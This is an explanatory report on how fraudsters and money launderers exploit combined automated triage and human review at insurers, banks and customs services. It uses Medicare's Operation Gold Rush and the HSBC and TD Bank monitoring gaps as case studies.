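# How adversaries exploit combined human and automated screening in fraud, money-laundering and customs control

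## How automated triage and human review divide the work

Banks, insurers and customs services handle far more transactions than their staff could read, so most of them look for crime in two steps. In the first, called triage, software sorts incoming cases by risk and marks the ones that look suspicious as alerts. In the second, people review each alert and decide whether to close or escalate it, a decision called its disposition. Every other case gets a low-risk verdict and passes with little or no human review. The whole sequence, from triage to the final decision, is called a screening pipeline.

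This division of labour saves a great deal of work, but criminals can exploit both stages. Someone who learns what triage flags can try to make a crime look low-risk, so that no reviewer, however skilled, opens the file. Someone who expects a review can prepare papers or a story that will satisfy the reviewer. There are documented cases in health insurance, banking and border control.

### From arrival to decision

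Suppose a customer of a US bank deposits cash at several branches and then wires the money abroad. The bank runs transaction monitoring, an automated search of payments for signs of money laundering. The search applies rules, called scenarios, that raise an alert when a payment meets their conditions. A scenario's condition might be that one customer's cash deposits within a week exceed a set total, called the threshold.

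The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* for its 2024 case against TD Bank, a large US retail bank, describes how software and analysts divide the work. If a payment meets the conditions of a scenario, the system generates an alert, which joins a queue. An analyst reviews the alert and judges whether the activity was suspicious. If it was, the analyst either escalates it for further investigation or has the bank file a suspicious activity report, which US banks must send to the authorities when they suspect a crime.

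The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice on the paperwork that reporting causes, splits the process into six stages: maintaining a monitoring system, reviewing alerts, building cases from those that seem real, reviewing the cases, documenting any decision not to report, and filing reports on the rest. FinCEN added that some cases have to go back to an earlier stage and that institutions don't have to organise themselves this way. It assumed that staff spend 25 minutes writing down why a case does not merit a report, but the list contains no such step for a payment that never raised an alert.

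Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, studied claims at Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, which resolves 99.9 percent of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. A rule-based engine assesses the risk of each claim when it arrives, but the choice of which claims to escalate also depends heavily on a few experienced handlers. A fraud investigation can end with the suspicion dismissed, with a suspicion too weak for the police, or with a police report. Some fraud investigations lead to a money-laundering investigation, which may end in a report to the authorities.

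In one case that Goldar and colleagues describe, a customer claimed for a damaged sports car worth about $80,000. While looking up part prices for the routine loss assessment, staff noticed that the car's interior and equipment did not match its registered chassis number. A technical inspection found signs that someone had altered the engraved number, and the car's electronics held a different one, which belonged to a vehicle reported stolen abroad. The insurer, Fremtind, refused the claim and reported its suspicion. By this account, staff became suspicious while handling the car's details for another purpose. A fully automated payout would remove this kind of chance discovery.

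Goldar and colleagues also tested a different form of triage, in which a model scores every claim as soon as the customer registers it. Unlike scenarios, which only determine whether to raise an alert, scores rank all the claims, so an insurer can set the threshold according to how many its investigators have time to review. Fremtind does not disclose its capacity but considers it realistic to review between 2 and 6 percent of claims.

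In an import declaration, the importer states the type, quantity, weight and value of the goods. The most common fraud is to understate the value to pay less duty. According to Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *GraphFC*, most customs administrations still rely on rules, though several have built machine-learning models. Such a model might pick out combinations like a gross weight above 100 kilograms and a quantity below five. Singh and colleagues propose a model that gives each declaration two scores, one for the likelihood of fraud and one for the extra revenue an inspection would bring, and officers inspect the highest-ranked declarations first. The officer then releases the goods as declared or demands more duty and perhaps a penalty. Inspections typically cover 5 percent of declarations or fewer, but practice varies a lot. In data on 90 countries, around 40 percent of the countries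 physically inspected less than 5 percent, and around 28 percent inspected 30 percent or more.

### Alert volumes and false alerts

The main reason for screening this way is the number of cases. US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). For 2019, FinCEN estimated that institutions reviewed about 5.56 million cases to produce 2.3 million new reports, and closed the other 3.2 million. At FinCEN's assumed 20 minutes per case, those reviews would have taken about 1.85 million hours, not counting time spent on alerts that never became cases. The estimate is rough because FinCEN took the average filing rate from a survey of 13 banks, 42 percent of cases, and applied it to every kind of institution.

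Regulators also want institutions to set priorities, and a rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would let them concentrate their anti-money-laundering resources on higher-risk areas. Reviewers' time is also limited. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out that if one fraud analyst outperformed the model and all colleagues, the best assignment in theory would send that analyst every case, which no real team could do. They therefore treat each person's capacity as a fixed limit. They also weigh the cost of a missed fraud separately from the cost of a false alarm.

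A common industry estimate is that 95 percent of alerts are false, a figure that Retail Banker International, a trade magazine, says "keeps popping up". The best available check is old, with data from 2017. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking association, found that participating institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed a little over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is one report for every 25 alerts, or 4 percent, which fits the industry estimate quite well.

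The 4 percent figure is approximate. It may be too low, because several alerts can feed into one case. But as FinCEN noted when it used the same survey, the alert count covered only money laundering while the reports also covered fraud, which makes the yield look too high. The 42 percent above is consistent with this figure because it counts only cases, meaning alerts that had already passed a first review. A more recent survey of Nordic banks by the consultancy EY gives no yield figure, but it also found that false alarms were a serious problem, and the banks expected more alerts over the following two years. FinCEN's yearly totals cover the reports that institutions file, not the alerts behind them.

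An alert counts as false when a reviewer closes it, and reviewers make mistakes. A filed report does not prove a crime either. Among the surveyed institutions that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of reports. The 95 percent figure is therefore best read as the share of alerts that reviewers close. It explains the constant pressure to raise thresholds. A bank that raises a threshold saves its analysts many pointless reviews, but it also classifies more payments as low-risk.

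### The joint blind spot

A joint blind spot is a kind of case that automated triage does not flag, so people never see it, or that reviewers see and then clear. *AMLgentex* (2025), a research project that simulates money laundering and its detection, includes both forms. The monitoring system may miss an illicit transaction, or the investigator may wrongly close the case. The result is the same for the criminal, but the difference matters to the institution because training, more time or a second opinion may help reviewers with cases they would otherwise clear, but not with cases that never reach them.

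A short formula keeps the two apart:

detection = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of flagged bad cases that reviewers escalate)

In a hypothetical example, a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are criminal. Triage flags 70 percent of the criminal payments, and reviewers escalate 80 percent of those. The detection rate is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the bank catches 560 criminal payments. Of the 440 it misses, 300 never reach a reviewer because triage doesn't flag them, and reviewers clear the other 140.

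Now suppose that the criminals adapt. When the US required banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000, for example, launderers responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) mentions. If such changes continue until triage flags only 10 percent of the criminal payments, and reviewers still catch 80 percent of those flagged, the detection rate falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

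| | Before the criminals adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by triage | 700 | 100 |
| Escalated by reviewers (caught) | 560 | 80 |
| Seen but cleared | 140 | 20 |
| Never seen | 300 | 900 |
| Share of flagged criminal payments escalated | 80% | 80% |

Detection can never exceed the share of criminal payments that triage flags. In the last row, triage flags only 100 of the 1,000, so even a perfect review team would catch no more than 100, and hiring better reviewers would help very little. A supervisor who re-examined all the alerts could still fairly conclude that the team was doing its job, because reviewers recognise four out of five of the criminal payments they see.

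The example keeps the reviewers' rate fixed at 80 percent, which is optimistic because people tend to miss more when true cases become rare, and some rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias). It also assumes that the criminal payments still in the queue are as easy to recognise as the earlier ones. If only the clumsiest criminals still trigger alerts, the reviewers' measured accuracy might even rise.

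In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) studied a similar set-up, in which a model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to a human. They argued that anyone building a model for such a pipeline should train and evaluate the pipeline as a whole, not the model alone. This seems right, and the formula implies the same. But they tested the idea on partly synthetic data in which the right answer for every case was known. To follow them, a bank would need to know how many criminal payments it had missed.

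### Why the institution's own data hide the loss

In the worked example, the only change the bank would notice is a drop in escalations from 560 to 80, and it could not tell what the drop meant. The same drop would occur if the criminals had not adapted but most had moved to another bank, leaving about 143 criminal payments of the old kind. Triage would flag 100 of these and reviewers would escalate 80, the same rates as before. The alerts and dispositions would look the same in both cases, but 920 criminal payments would get through if the criminals had adapted and 63 if most had left. If criminals used the new method in addition to the old one, escalations would not drop at all. With the original 1,000 criminal payments continuing and another 900 passing unflagged, the bank would still catch 560, but its detection rate would fall from 56 to 29 percent.

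A case receives a label, the recorded answer of criminal or harmless, only after someone has examined it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes the resulting problem in insurance, where an insurer observes fraud only in the claims it investigates because only investigation can establish fraud with high certainty. When an institution later retrains its triage model on these labels, it has to decide how to treat the cases nobody reviewed, and neither of the obvious choices works well.

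One choice is to label uninvestigated cases as harmless, as in the data that Goldar and colleagues used. Their "legitimate" class holds about 2.5 million claims that Fremtind had never investigated. The data also include 148 claims reported for suspected laundering, 1,582 that investigators concluded were fraud and 1,800 where the evidence fell short. In the payments example, 300 criminal payments that nobody reviewed would be labelled harmless before the criminals adapt, and 900 afterwards. A few hundred wrong labels among a million payments hardly change what a model learns about ordinary customers. But they may be nearly all the examples of the criminals' current method, and the retrained model would then treat that method as a sign that a payment is harmless.

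The other choice is to leave unreviewed cases out of the training data. Revelas and colleagues simulated this for an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Each claim has two characteristics, both between 0 and 1, and each characteristic has a weight for how strongly it indicates fraud. The true weights are 1 and 1, but the insurer's initial estimates are 2 and 1. The insurer therefore always picks a claim with both characteristics at their maximum. The outcomes of such claims give information only about the sum of the two weights, so any pair with the right sum fits the data equally well. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled on wrong values, but they settled on the true ones when the insurer chose claims partly at random.

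This is a toy model with two variables, and the general conditions under which an insurer learns the truth remain a conjecture in the paper. The harm to a real portfolio is hard to measure because, as Revelas and colleagues note, doing so would require a randomly chosen set of fully investigated claims. But the mechanism does not depend on the details. More data does not help if it all comes from the same narrow range of claims.

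Singh and colleagues trained standard models on random samples of different sizes, drawn from around two million customs declarations in a country that had labelled all of them. The models did about equally well when at least 30 percent of the declarations had labels, but much worse below that level, and most countries label less than 30 percent. An actual customs service also has labels mainly for declarations that its rules had already flagged as suspicious, not for a random sample, so its models probably face a harder problem than the test suggests.

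Missing labels distort evaluation as well as training. Goldar and colleagues' best model placed almost two-thirds of the laundering cases among the top 2 to 6 percent of claims, where a random ordering would have placed about 4 percent of them. But Fremtind's investigators had already caught all the laundering cases in the test. The result therefore shows a large improvement in finding the kind of claim that Fremtind already knew how to find, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would find schemes that no handler had suspected.

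Wrongly cleared cases at least leave a file that someone could reopen, but a second look may be rare. Alves and colleagues observe that often only one expert judges each case, so there is no disagreement to draw attention to a mistake. If the bank treats dispositions as the truth, the 140 cleared payments enter the next round of training as false alarms and count as a reason to flag fewer payments like them.

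Information from outside the pipeline can fill part of the gap, but how much depends on the crime. A cardholder who finds a strange charge will usually complain, whether or not triage flagged the payment, and the complaint supplies a label. Money laundering has no direct victim to complain, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* points out, and banks get little feedback on the reports they file. Government investigations can take months, according to *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), and banks rarely learn how they end. The US government itself does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its law enforcement agencies, according to GAO (2024), the audit office of the US Congress. In Norway, Goldar and colleagues searched public court records for the 148 claims that Fremtind had reported and found no prosecutions for money laundering.

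## Medicare claims: correct paperwork and purchased suppliers

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are disabled or at least 65, pays most claims without anyone reading them. In *Criminal Prosecution as a Deterrent to Health Care Fraud*, Malcolm Sparrow (2009), a Harvard professor who had studied fraud controls across the health industry, told a US Senate subcommittee why this attracts thieves. He argued that insurers confused payment accuracy with crime control. Payment accuracy means processing each claim correctly, assuming its contents are true, while crime control means checking whether they are. Sparrow thought the industry did payment accuracy well and crime control terribly.

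### What automated processing checks

A claim for equipment such as a catheter lists the patient, the supplier, the doctor who ordered it, the date and the cost. Software checks that the claim is complete and meets Medicare's rules, such as those on which services a provider may bill together. These checks cannot establish that the doctor ever met the patient or that the catheter arrived. Sparrow's rule for anyone who wanted to steal from the programme was to "learn to bill your lies correctly". A computer would then usually pay the claim in full and on time, with no human involvement. The controls worked better on disputes over pricing or the limits of coverage, where the provider may be telling the truth about the treatment and the only question is whether Medicare should pay for it.

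Much of this still holds. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2026), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, applies automated checks to every claim before payment, while people generally review less than 1 percent. A claim that passes is in effect treated as low-risk, although the checks test compliance, not the risk of fraud. Even in a manual review, clinicians judge the claim from medical records that the provider supplies. Someone who bills for an invented treatment can also fabricate the records, and GAO mentions a concern that artificial intelligence could produce such records in bulk.

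Medicare has traditionally paid claims with correct paperwork first and tried to recover the money later if the claims proved false, an approach often called "pay and chase". This suits honest suppliers, who may already have paid for the equipment, but works badly against people who plan to disappear. For fiscal years 2022 to 2024, CMS credited recoveries with $652 million. It credited suspensions, which stop payments to a suspected provider during an investigation, with about $2.6 billion, though that figure is a projection.

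Audits after payment can have the same weakness as the checks before it. From 1996 to 2002 the inspector general of the US health department audited random samples of paid claims, so the results did not depend on which claims already looked suspicious. But the auditors worked from their desks, did not contact most patients, and assumed the records they received were true. The measured rate of overpayment fell from 14 percent to between 6 and 7 percent, and the government took credit for halving the problem. As Sparrow pointed out, the audits would have missed most claims for services that nobody had provided. GAO wrote in 2026 that there was still no reliable estimate of fraud in Medicare.

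### What a rejected claim teaches

Some false claims fail the automated checks. A thief who buys a list of patients' Medicare numbers will probably get a few that belong to people who have died, gone to prison or left the country. For years Medicare paid many of these claims too. The inspector general found $20.6 million in 1997 payments for services to patients who were already dead, and Senate investigators later found at least $60 million paid over eight years for items supposedly ordered by dead doctors. The inspector general usually advised getting better data on deaths and rejecting such claims automatically.

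Sparrow thought this would help the thief. Suppose someone bills for 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have died. If Medicare rejects those 100 claims and gives the reason, the thief learns which names to drop and still collects on the other 9,900. The next batch will contain no obvious errors, so it will be harder to detect than the first.

Sparrow proposed instead that Medicare treat a claim for a dead patient as evidence about whoever sent it. Medicare would hold every other claim from the same source and send investigators, because a business that bills for dead patients is probably also dishonest in its claims for living ones. Sparrow also suggested that the schemes behind such claims might be at least 100 times as large as the claims. That follows if about 1 percent of the names on a stolen list are bad, but Sparrow admitted that there was no empirical evidence on the size of the schemes.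 Some of these claims could also be clerical mistakes. Still, the argument for looking at the whole supplier does not depend on the exact multiple.

### Operation Gold Rush

Operation Gold Rush, an investigation that led to charges in June 2025, is the largest test of these ideas so far. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2025) of 11 people in Brooklyn, a criminal organisation based in Russia and elsewhere billed Medicare about $10.6 billion between August 2022 and September 2024. It billed mainly for urinary catheters and glucose monitors, and delivered almost none of them. Much of this remains an allegation, although several people have pleaded guilty to laundering the proceeds.

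The organisation allegedly bought more than 30 equipment suppliers that Medicare had already enrolled. Since 2011, GAO reports, CMS has visited new suppliers' premises and collected their owners' fingerprints for criminal background checks. Someone who buys an enrolled supplier takes over a business that has already passed these checks. The new owner must file a fresh application, which Medicare must approve before it pays any more claims, but the organisation allegedly never filed one. It allegedly installed nominee owners, many of them recently arrived foreigners, who signed the company papers while others abroad kept control.

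Medicare had made its earlier judgement about different people, but that judgement stayed attached to the company and its billing number. Smugglers who use trusted travellers as carriers, and launderers who reuse quiet bank accounts, exploit earlier judgements in much the same way.

The organisation allegedly filled in the claims with the stolen identities of more than a million Americans and the identification numbers of real doctors who knew nothing about it. Because the patients, doctors and suppliers all existed, a claim could be false in every important respect without containing an error that software would catch. The indictment does not explain how the organisation learned what would pass, but little of this was secret, because Medicare gives providers online access to its billing manuals. The suppliers also sent their claims through a single billing company. GAO investigators posing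 as fraudsters bought patients' Medicare numbers online and confirmed that they were valid.

Patients noticed the claims because Medicare sends them statements of what it has processed in their names. Medicare and its contractors received over 400,000 complaints about these suppliers. One man who complained told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review, that Medicare's representatives seemed "nonplussed". Unlike most money laundering, this fraud produced many reports from outside the screening pipeline, but patients could report a claim only after Medicare had processed it.

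### Why other insurers paid when Medicare did not

Medicare was due to pay about $4.45 billion on these claims. It paid about $41 million, according to CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), and the rest went into escrow. But Medicare normally covers only 80 percent of equipment costs. Many patients have a supplemental insurer that pays the other 20 percent, and the Justice Department estimates these insurers paid the suppliers about $900 million, some 22 times as much as Medicare.

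One reason, according to the indictment, is that supplemental insurers had a contractual duty to pay their share of any claim that Medicare had processed, even if Medicare then suspended its own payment. Another, according to GAO, is that when CMS suspends a supplier, Medicare still processes the supplier's claims as usual and only withholds the money. The claims therefore showed as approved in the computer system that connects Medicare with the supplemental insurers.

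Until December 2025, CMS generally did not tell supplemental insurers which suppliers it had suspended, because it was concerned about due process and suppliers' privacy and was unsure whether it had the authority to share the information. Withholding it did little to keep suspects from learning of a suspension, since their Medicare payments stopped. According to the indictment, the organisation then relied on the supplemental insurers, which typically posted cheques to the suppliers' addresses, and placed employees there to collect them.

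In Sparrow's terms, the approval served payment accuracy and the suspension served crime control. Medicare had learned to do both, but it told the other insurers only about the approval. They had good reason to think "approved" meant paid, although Medicare was not paying these suppliers.

GAO found that many private insurers had identified suppliers in the scheme through their own analysis, and that some had withheld payment, either by demanding medical records first or by gathering their own evidence of fraud. This makes the insurers' losses harder to estimate. Industry representatives told GAO that private insurers may have paid "tens of millions of dollars" to 15 suspended suppliers, far below the Justice Department's $900 million. GAO says the total is unknown.

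The Justice Department counted about 19 suppliers from August 2022 onwards, while GAO looked at 15 suppliers in 2023 and 2024. This difference probably does not explain the whole gap between the two figures. If Medicare's 80 percent came to $4.45 billion, the remaining 20 percent came to about $1.1 billion. In 2022, 77 percent of people in traditional Medicare had private supplemental cover, so private insurers would have paid roughly $860 million if they had covered every claim. The $900 million estimate therefore seems to require that hardly any of them withheld payment, which conflicts with what they told GAO. It looks high, unless the Justice Department has payment records that GAO did not see. Even the industry's figure is in the same range as Medicare's own loss, although private insurers cover a much smaller share of each claim.

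CMS now plans to send supplemental insurers a monthly list of suspended suppliers. This should help, but CMS says an insurer cannot refuse a claim solely because the supplier is on the list and must find its own grounds. A fraudulent supplier can also bill millions of dollars between lists. CBS News reported that one nominee owner's company had billed about $7 million for catheters in a week.

### Detection from billing patterns

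The case is also good evidence for automated screening. Medicare paid less than 1 percent of the money it was due to pay, although Sparrow's testimony might lead one to expect every false claim to go through. Officials credit data analysis for detecting the billing.

Billing totals revealed a problem that individual claims did not, even without showing which bills were false. One claim for one patient's catheters looks ordinary, and a consultant who spoke to Fierce Healthcare for *'A giant unknown'* pointed out that no claims system can detect whether the identity on it is stolen. BenefitsPRO (2024) reported figures from an association of doctors' and hospitals' groups showing that seven suppliers went from billing for 14 patients to billing for more than 400,000 within two years. Medicare received catheter bills for over 450,000 people in 2023, compared with about 50,000 in earlier years.

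CMS's models use this kind of evidence. They look for sudden jumps in billing, compare suppliers with their peers, and check whether suppliers and patients are implausibly far apart. One of CMS's main tools, the Fraud Prevention System, gives each provider a risk score, which contractors use to decide whom to investigate first. The models generally do not judge whether an individual claim is fraudulent, and CMS officials say they have no authority to deny a claim based on data analysis alone. They can instead suspend payment on all of a supplier's claims, much as Sparrow had recommended, without having to prove that a particular catheter never arrived.

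GAO also describes a growing number of "bust-out" schemes, in which a provider suddenly submits a huge volume of claims and tries to collect before anyone reacts. In 2023 CMS and some of its contractors responded by running their analysis earlier, so they could spot a surge before Medicare paid the claims.

It is less clear how much the software contributed. CMS's announcement credits the Justice Department's data team and its partners, but patients were also complaining in huge numbers, and doctors' and hospitals' groups had noticed the surge in their own data. CMS estimates that revocations, which end a provider's right to bill Medicare, saved about $7 billion in fiscal year 2024 in cases with no link to the Fraud Prevention System. Most of that sum concerned the catheter suppliers. Other models may well have found these suppliers first, but the public record does not separate the models'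 contribution from that of the complaints.

The share of money stopped also somewhat overstates how well the screening worked. Sending another false claim costs almost nothing, so a group that expects Medicare to block most of its bills has good reason to send more. The 99 percent success rate was also against a fraud that was extremely easy to see in aggregate. A supplier that added a few false claims to a real business each month would produce no such jump. It would also steal far less, so analysis of totals still limits the damage, but this analysis is little help in finding small frauds, which may go on for years.

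According to the indictment, the suppliers also used the same billing company and the same agent for their company filings, and the people running them logged in from shared internet addresses. Each supplier might look like a separate small business until someone compared these records. The indictment does not say whether anyone did so before the investigation began.

### Prosecutions and changes to supplier enrolment

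By the end of June 2025, prosecutors had charged 19 people in five federal districts, and authorities had arrested 12 of them. Seven of the 11 defendants in the Brooklyn indictment were still at large, including the alleged supervisor, according to the IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025). Even with a large international investigation to pursue the money after payment, the government had seized only about $27.7 million, or 3 percent of the roughly $941 million it believes Medicare and the supplemental insurers paid.

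Several convictions have followed, mostly of people who moved the money:

- In February 2026 a former bank employee admitted helping to launder more than $8 million, as the Justice Department's *Brooklyn Banker Pleads Guilty to Laundering Proceeds of Medicare Fraud* describes.
- In May a judge sentenced a New York business owner to 37 months in prison for conspiring to launder nearly $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *New York Business Owner Sentenced to Prison for Using Shell Companies*.
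- In August an Ohio man admitted laundering about $3.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Ohio Man Pleads Guilty to Laundering Health Care Fraud Proceeds* (2026).
- In December a courier from the Brooklyn indictment pleaded guilty to a laundering conspiracy. McClallen (2026), in *Estonian Money Mule Pleads Guilty in $3 Million Medicare Fraud Laundering Scheme*, gives his sentencing date as April 26, 2027.

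The indictment alleges that the organisation sent its nominee owners to particular branches and "sympathetic bankers", who opened accounts that the banks should have refused and made transfers that would otherwise have drawn more scrutiny. The bank employee's plea matters because more training for reviewers would not have helped where the person handling the case was working for the organisation.

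The arrests apparently did not stop the billing. The authorities caught the New York business owner at an airport in September 2024. *Man charged in $1.3B DME fraud scheme* (Becker's ASC Review) reports that prosecutors allege a Pennsylvania supplier linked to the same organisation billed at least $1.3 billion between February and July 2025. In June 2026 prosecutors charged two more alleged launderers in connection with nearly $3 billion in claims. *District of NH and New England Strike Force Charge Money Laundering Operation* (InDepthNH, 2026) reports that at least $12.5 million of insurers' money reached one supplier in that case. These charges are also unproven, but they fit the original indictment, which alleges that the organisation replaced each supplier the authorities shut down.

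CMS has since tightened the rules on buying suppliers. Since January 1, 2026, a supplier must enrol again as a new supplier if a majority stake changes hands within 36 months of its first enrolment or its last such sale (Foley & Lardner, *CMS’s New DMEPOS Enrollment Moratorium*). On February 27, CMS also stopped enrolling new medical supply companies for six months. The freeze covered sales within the same 36-month window but exempted other changes of ownership (JD Supra, *CMS Imposes Six-Month Moratorium on Medicare Enrollment of DMEPOS Suppliers*). CMS let the freeze expire on August 27 (McDermott, *CMS Medicare DMEPOS supplier enrollment moratorium expires*, 2026).

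The 36-month rule makes it harder to enrol or buy a company and quickly sell it on. It does less to prevent the sale of an older supplier with a long clean record, which is arguably the kind whose record is worth most. It also doesn't stop buyers from failing to report a purchase, since the organisation allegedly ignored an existing duty to report. However, the organisation did file the new owners' names with state company registers, because it needed those papers to open bank accounts. If CMS regularly compared its own list of owners with the state registers, it could find unreported sales.

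## HSBC and TD Bank: payments that monitoring never examined

Medicare's software checked every false catheter claim, but HSBC and TD Bank left whole kinds of payment out of transaction monitoring, so no scenario applied to those payments and no analyst could receive an alert about them. In effect, each bank judged them low-risk in advance, without examining them individually. Launderers moved hundreds of millions of dollars through both banks. The two cases also give unusually direct evidence of how criminals compare banks.

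### HSBC: one risk rating for a whole country

HSBC Bank USA, the American arm of the London-based bank, handled wire transfers for foreign banks, including its sister company HSBC Mexico. According to the Department of Justice's statement of facts for its 2012 settlement with HSBC, HSBC Bank USA rated each country's risk as standard, medium, cautionary or high, in ascending order. It knowingly set its thresholds so that wires from customers in standard and medium countries received no automated monitoring unless it had classed the customer itself as high-risk. Between 2006 and 2009, this exempted over $200 trillion of the $300 trillion in wires that the bank processed.

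The bank gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, so more than 316,000 wires from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion, went unmonitored until May 2009, when the bank raised the rating to high. The low rating was hard to defend even at the time, because the US State Department had named Mexico a "jurisdiction of primary concern" for money laundering in 2000, and in April 2006 FinCEN had warned banks that smuggled drug cash was returning to the US through Mexican institutions. Many of HSBC's compliance officers knew of these warnings.

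Country ratings also affected existing alerts. In 2008 the bank lowered another country's rating from cautionary to medium and then summarily cleared more than 4,000 waiting alerts, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012).

The alerts that reached people got little attention. In March 2008, four employees reviewed 13,000 to 15,000 wire alerts a month. If each worked 21 eight-hour days, they had about three minutes per alert. By the time of the settlement, about 430 people did this work. FinCEN found that staff had often cleared alerts without adequate review. When the bank later re-examined alerts and sampled past transactions, it filed hundreds of late suspicious activity reports, covering several billion dollars. More reviewers would have helped with the alerts, but not with the Mexican wires, which rarely triggered any.

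At least $881 million in drug money passed through HSBC Bank USA. Traffickers smuggled dollars into Mexico and deposited them at HSBC Mexico, which sold its surplus banknotes to HSBC Bank USA. Much of the money also returned by wire, as payment to US exporters. The American bank had no automated monitoring for banknotes. One or two compliance officers covered 500 to 600 banknote customers. In July 2006, weeks after FinCEN's warning, the bank stopped its monthly reviews of cash from sister companies.

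Some evidence suggests that traffickers knew HSBC Mexico was an easy place to launder money. In February 2008 its chief executive learned that Mexican police had a recording of a drug lord saying that it was the place to do so. The Department of Justice alleges, and HSBC does not contest, that lax controls made it the preferred bank of cartels and launderers, who packed cash in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows. Breuer, the prosecutor who announced the settlement, said they "didn't have to try very hard" (*Assistant Attorney General Lanny A. Breuer Speaks at the HSBC Press Conference*).

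The traffickers knew what the Mexican branches would accept, which they could learn by making deposits. This evidence does not show that they knew about the American risk rating, but the gap in American monitoring helped them either way. HSBC's group management knew about the problems in Mexico but did not tell the American bank, so the people monitoring the wires may have known less about HSBC Mexico than some of its criminal customers did.

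### TD Bank: 92 percent of transactions

TD Bank excluded payments by type rather than by country rating. According to the Department of Justice, from about 2011 it did not monitor most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, or domestic automated clearing house (ACH) payments, which Americans use for wages and regular bills. Between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024, its system did not examine 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion, which were 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value.

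Most of this money was presumably legitimate. The three laundering networks in the case moved about $671 million, less than 0.004 percent of the unmonitored total, and much of that was cash, which TD failed to monitor properly for a different reason. The $18.3 trillion therefore measures how much the bank did not examine, and the amount of crime it missed is unknown. FinCEN announced with its penalty that TD had agreed to an independent search of its past transactions for any it should have reported.

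HSBC had made a bad judgement about Mexico, whereas TD seems never to have decided that ACH payments were safe. TD started in 2008 with ready-made scenarios from its software vendor and did not systematically review what they left out. In 2012 it raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to medium, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed scenarios to fill the gap, but an executive rejected the idea. Another employee raised the idea in 2019 and 2020, without success.

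FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives more detail, although TD neither admits nor denies the findings that go beyond its guilty plea. When a regulator noticed the ACH gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated these payments low-risk, but it later could not find any record of such an analysis. For several years its internal assessments had also listed ACH payments as covered, although the system examined only international ones, and nobody had checked the list against what the software received.

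As in the earlier payments example, the bank's alert figures could not reveal this gap. To find it, someone had to compare the bank's products with the inputs to its monitoring system. Some TD employees did so and told their managers.

### Zelle and the thresholds for wires

TD also monitored some payments in name only. In April 2017 it began offering personal customers Zelle, a service for sending money from person to person by phone. According to the Department of Justice, TD ran no Zelle payments through its monitoring system until March 2020. That August it added them, without adjusting the thresholds, to two existing scenarios designed for suspicious wire transfers.

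| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold, money received | $10,000 | 5 days |
| Alert threshold, money sent | $9,000 | 5 days |
| TD's daily limit on Zelle | $2,500 | 1 day |
| TD's monthly limit on Zelle | $10,000 | 30 days |

To reach either threshold through Zelle alone, a customer would have had to use nearly the whole month's allowance within five days. Few customers, honest or criminal, would do that. TD's customers made or received about 300 million Zelle payments between 2017 and 2023, worth some $75 billion, so the average payment was about $250. The Department of Justice concluded that the scenarios targeted activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". According to FinCEN, TD expected the scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month.

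In July 2021 TD executives nevertheless told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, that the bank was doing "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, but FinCEN found that TD had described the scenarios to at least one regulator without giving their thresholds. Without the thresholds, an outsider could not see the problem. The number of alerts that Zelle payments had raised would have been much more informative than a list of monitored products, which would have shown nothing wrong.

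TD's staff understood the mismatch, and one employee wrote that suspicious Zelle payments got lost among the much larger wires. In August 2020 the bank dropped a plan to add Zelle to some scenarios for terrorist financing because a test predicted too many alerts. It considered a scenario designed for Zelle instead, but put the project on hold in late 2021. According to FinCEN, management considered new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required. The Zelle scenario started in February 2023, almost six years after Zelle's introduction.

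Employees caught some of what the scenarios missed. In May 2021 an analyst was investigating possible human trafficking that another employee had referred manually. Many of the accounts used Zelle and similar services, and no automated alert had flagged the activity, some of which was months old. The discovery depended on an employee noticing something odd, as it did with the Norwegian insurer's stolen sports car.

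### The retired cash scenario

Around 2011, TD switched off several scenarios that looked for large cash activity by businesses. It planned to test the thresholds, adjust them and switch the scenarios back on, but they stayed off until late 2022.

In March 2021 a laundering group began using accounts at TD for at least five shell companies, which posed as dealers in gold, diamonds and jewellery. The group deposited over $122 million in cash into one account, and the monitoring system raised no alerts on it. The Department of Justice estimates that the retired scenario would have raised about 161 alerts over 13 months. The scenario would also have raised 271 alerts on the business accounts of another network, led by a man staff knew as David.

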